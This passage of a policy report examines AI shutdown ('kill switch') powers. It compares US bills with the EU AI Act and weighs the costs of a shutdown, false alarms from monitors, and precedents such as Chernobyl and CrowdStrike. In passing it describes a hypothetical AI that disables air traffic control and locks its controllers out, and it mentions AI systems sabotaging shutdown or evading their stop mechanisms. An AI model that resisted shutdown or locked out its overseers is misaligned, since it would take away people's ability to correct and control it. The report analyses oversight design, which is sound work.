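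Officials also need to know where the evidence comes from, because companies have a reason to exaggerate a flaw if reporting it can take a rival's product off the market. In June, the finding against Fable 5 came from Amazon, a competitor, and Anthropic complained that month that it had seen only verbal evidence. The FRONTIER Act would entitle a developer to see everything the secretary relied on, which would at least let the developer answer such a report.

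Dario Amodei wants government to act earlier. His November 2026 proposals would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block a training run it considered too risky, though he opposes a general pause. Blocking a training run is a halt rather than an emergency shutdown, and it would happen before any copies of the model were in use. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, with even less evidence than they had about Fable 5.

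Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. The charge has some merit because Anthropic already employs large safety and policy teams and could meet new requirements more cheaply than a newcomer. A government that blocked the next generation of models would also protect the companies with the best current ones. The charge is much less convincing against a shutdown power like that in H.R. 9917, which would exempt companies that earn less than $500 million in revenue from their models and let officials switch off the market leaders' products.

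### The powers compared

The table covers powers to order a company to stop or withdraw an AI system. SB 1047 and the AI Emergency Button Act would have left that decision to the developer, while SB 53 and the Stop Rogue AI Act create no such power.

| Measure and status | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Appeal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act; in House committee | Sabotaged shutdown, unintended deaths or damage, concealment, or loss of control, outside testing | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Any proportionate step up to full shutdown, with no expiry date | Secretary within 48 hours, without suspending the order; appeals court within 60 days | $20 million a day |
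| FRONTIER Act, provisional order; not passed | Preliminary judgement that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use for up to 45 days | Hearing on request within 10 days; courts only on constitutional claims | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations |
| FRONTIER Act, final order; not passed | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | The same for 90 days, renewable | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court | The same |
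| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; in force, enforceable since August 2026 | Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | EU courts; filing a case does not suspend the measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; main duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | System presents a risk and breaks the rules | National market regulators | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | National courts | Generally 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

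## The costs and dangers of a shutdown

A kill switch that works as intended can still do harm. Services that depend on the model may fail when it stops, somebody may press the switch by mistake or for political ends, and an attacker may take control of it. As Perez notes, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Services that depend on the model

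In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that withdrawing a model could disrupt its customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, because many of them are likely to depend on the same few models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they share a model. For example, a hospital cannot send patients to a neighboring one if both have lost the same booking system.

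Customers can move to another model, as Cosmic's did during the 18-day suspension of June 2026, but only if that model's provider has spare chips. Suppose three equally large providers each use 80% of their capacity. If one shuts down, the other two can take on only half of its work, and a sixth of all requests go unanswered. To cover the loss of any one provider, all three would have to run at two-thirds of capacity or less. Withdrawing a single model is much less disruptive, because its developer can run an older model on the same chips.

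Shutting down a model that helps run physical infrastructure could be expensive. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of a long blackout at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand. It uses this figure to estimate the damage from an AI that disrupts power grids, but the same figure applies to a blackout caused by shutting an AI down. At that rate, a shutdown that cut off 1,000 megawatts for eight hours would cost $80 million to $120 million.

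A sudden stop can also leave things in a dangerous state. In July 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, dealt with a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train. They shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled down into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving patient records to a new database might leave doctors unsure which copy is current.

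### Mistakes, politics and sabotage

The easier a switch is to use, the more often people will misuse it. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. He said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. He could send the warning alone, and the correction took 38 minutes because the agency had no message ready to cancel it.

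A government might shut down a model to punish its developer, or to silence a popular chatbot before an election. The Pentagon's illegal measures against Anthropic make the first worry realistic. A right to appeal helps, but the damage can continue after a shutdown ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but officials issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites one estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost, though the government estimated in 2010 that the halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000.

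An attacker could trigger the switch to hurt everyone who relies on the model, or disable the switch before misusing the model. In 2017, investigators discovered malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The malware, later named Triton, could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

Switches that stop a system by default are especially easy to trigger. Mark Nitzberg, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, suggests that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute. Anyone who blocked the messages could stop the chips, as with the chip licences CNAS proposed. Even without an attacker, a message service that worked 99.99% of the time would be down for about 53 minutes a year.

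### The argument that a kill switch would cause the disaster

Some critics conclude that the law should not require a kill switch at all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, appeared six days after the AI Kill Switch Act. It describes a hypothetical AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and locked its controllers out of its servers. It argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem and "will invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

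CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, also an opinion article, calls the switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It warns that as agents become part of banking, power and water systems, the bill would build a point of failure into all of them. It questions whether any foreign government would want American agents that their developers must be able to turn off remotely. It concedes that the comparison with the Clipper chip is limited, because that chip's flaw threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

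Lieu (2026), the bill's sponsor, replies in *AI is already too powerful* that factories, subways and power grids already have kill switches, and that regulators routinely recall dangerous food, toys and cars. He says the bill would restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less would work. Without such a law, he argues, officials have no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

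The backdoor argument is weak for models that developers host themselves. Developers can already withdraw these models, as Anthropic did in June, and they would still operate the switch under the bill. A bank that uses a hosted model already depends on a switch that someone else controls. But the law would push developers to build faster and more complete switches, which would be more valuable to an attacker. The worry about foreign customers is harder to answer, because a formal power to order a shutdown would confirm what many of them already fear.

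The switch would cause a disaster only if an essential service relied on one model, had no fallback, and lost the model without warning. Companies and governments can prevent each of these, so the risk is a stronger reason to set conditions on how people use a switch than to have none. The Examiner's scenario, in which an AI has locked out its controllers, does not show that a switch is dangerous either, because the switch would no longer work.

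Perez found some evidence that people more often fail to stop a harmful system. He had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. But a database of harms cannot show how often stopping a system would have been a mistake.

### When a stop is worth its cost

The earlier comparison of a $100 million shutdown with a $10 billion catastrophe assumed that stopping would prevent all the harm. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, also covers stops that come too late for that. Stop the system when

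p × a × L > C

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster if nobody acts, *a* is the share of the harm that stopping would prevent, *L* is the total loss in a disaster, and *C* is the total loss from stopping, including harm to everyone who depends on the system.

In an example with the same two figures, staff see signs of an attack that would do its damage evenly over ten hours. They think there is a 2% chance that the attack is real.

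| Time of the stop | *a* | Expected harm averted | Worth $100 million? | Lowest *p* that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.0 | $200 million | Yes | 1% |
| After 1 hour | 0.9 | $180 million | Yes | 1.1% |
| After 5 hours | 0.5 | $100 million | Break-even | 2% |
| After 8 hours | 0.2 | $40 million | No | 5% |

Waiting also gives staff time to learn more. If new evidence raised *p* to 10% by the fifth hour, stopping would avert an expected $500 million and would clearly be worthwhile. But if the attack was real, half of the damage would already have happened. A short pause is often a better way to gain time. If a full-day shutdown costs $100 million and the cost builds up evenly, a one-hour pause costs about $4 million.

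Losses at the American trading firm Knight Capital show how quickly the share of harm that a shutdown can avert falls with delay. On 1 August 2012, faulty software began sending unintended orders as the stock market opened, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have averted 89% of them, and a stop after half an hour only 33%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them.

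If stopping makes the disaster worse, *a* is negative. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drove control rods with graphite ends into the reactor. The graphite briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that this effect may well have been the decisive factor in the surge that destroyed the reactor. Chernobyl is the best precedent for the Examiner's headline, though the cause was a design flaw that engineers later reduced in similar reactors.

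The rule is less useful in the worst cases. If *L* is human extinction, even a tiny *p* seems to justify any shutdown, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure. An operator who followed the rule literally might never run a powerful model.

### Most alarms will be false

People can easily overestimate *p*, the probability that the danger is real, after an alarm. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of runs correctly.

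Whether an alarm should trigger an automatic stop depends on how much would be stopped. Suppose a dangerous run would do $1 million of damage and a pause would avert 90% of it. An alarm then justifies spending up to about $800 to pause and check that run, so an automatic pause makes sense if the check costs $20. Shutting down the whole product for a day at a cost of $100 million would make sense only if the possible loss exceeded about $124 billion. At 10 million runs a day, shutting the product down after every alarm would keep it off permanently.

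Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) warns that false alarms erode trust in emergency systems, though it describes missed emergencies as more dangerous. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

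Nuclear engineers reduce false alarms by combining sensors, often so that a reactor shuts down only if at least two of four sensor channels detect a problem. If four independent AI monitors had the error rates above, at least two would flag 99.6% of dangerous runs but only 0.06% of harmless ones, and about one alarm in 60 would be real. The improvement depends on the monitors making different mistakes, so four copies of the same model would help little.

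### Lessons from other emergency stops

American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week of its introduction. On 7 January 2016, share prices fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute halt. Within minutes of reopening, they reached the limit that ended trading for the day, less than half an hour after the market had first opened. Regulators suspended the system that evening. It probably failed because traders rushed to sell before the next halt.

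AI companies could copy stock exchanges by adopting a public rule for a short, automatic pause, so that people don't have to argue about whether to stop during an emergency. But everyone can see a share index, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI system is. A known trigger could also change behaviour, as it seems to have done in China's stock market. For example, a company might avoid recording incidents that would lead to a shutdown.

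Nuclear plants are a better model for shutdowns that must happen before a person can act. Their operators also have reason to avoid needless shutdowns, because the US regulator increases its scrutiny of a reactor that has more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation. Electricity grids keep enough power in reserve to replace a large plant that suddenly stops, but no rule requires AI companies to keep spare chips for one another's customers.

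A nuclear reactor can remain dangerous after the reaction stops. The reactors operating at Fukushima in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. Three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. AI agents can likewise leave work running after they stop. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can define a reactor's safe state in advance, and a reactor does not look for ways around its shutdown system.

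The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when a widely used product suddenly fails. On 19 July 2024, the security company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

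An AI shutdown could similarly hit many customers of one supplier at once, and some would take much longer to recover than the supplier. It would probably do less damage to each customer today, because the customers' own computers would keep working and the developer could restore the model centrally. That advantage will shrink as companies hand more work to agents and keep fewer people who can do it.

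### What a safe switch needs

People are more likely to use a switch well if they have practised. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. When a woman became trapped in the same escalator in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view of Eran Kahana of Stanford, who told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

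Few companies seem ready for a shutdown. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reported. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such a gap. In a useful drill, a company would withdraw a model from real customers at a quiet hour, with notice, and measure how long every copy took to stop and which services failed. As Hawaii's false alert shows, staff also need a clear way to tell a drill from an emergency and a prepared way to cancel a mistaken order.

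Customers need a fallback that they have tested. Guccione recommends that companies list the AI models in their important processes, along with each model's provider, data and connected systems. They can then arrange a second provider, or keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand. In an emergency, the developer should block a harmful agent's accounts before customers switch over, or the agent may gain access to the fallback too.

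Requiring two people to approve a large shutdown makes mistakes and sabotage less likely but can cause delay. If each authorised person can respond quickly enough 80% of the time, two named people will both do so only 64% of the time. If any two of five people can approve the stop, enough of them will respond over 99% of the time. One person should still be able to pause a single run, because a mistaken pause does little harm. Perez adds that the system should verify who sent a stop order and what that person may stop.

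Staged measures, such as slowing a system before withdrawing it, limit the harm if the shutdown proves unnecessary. Staff can also let agents finish a step that would be dangerous to interrupt. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. But each stage takes time, which lowers *a*. If an attack is spreading within minutes, staff need permission to go straight to a full shutdown.

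Before a restart, someone has to check what the system did and what it left running. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a business whose agent has sent a payment instruction, and which must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be cancelled. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it set no date for the plane's return. It lifted the ban after 20 months, once it had specified the changes each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez wants AI shutdown orders likewise to state what must change before a system can resume, and who may certify that the changes have been made.

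An accident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows why the person who approves a restart should know how the last shutdown went. On 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that it had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment the automatic system should have acted, so the plant had restarted with the fault still there.
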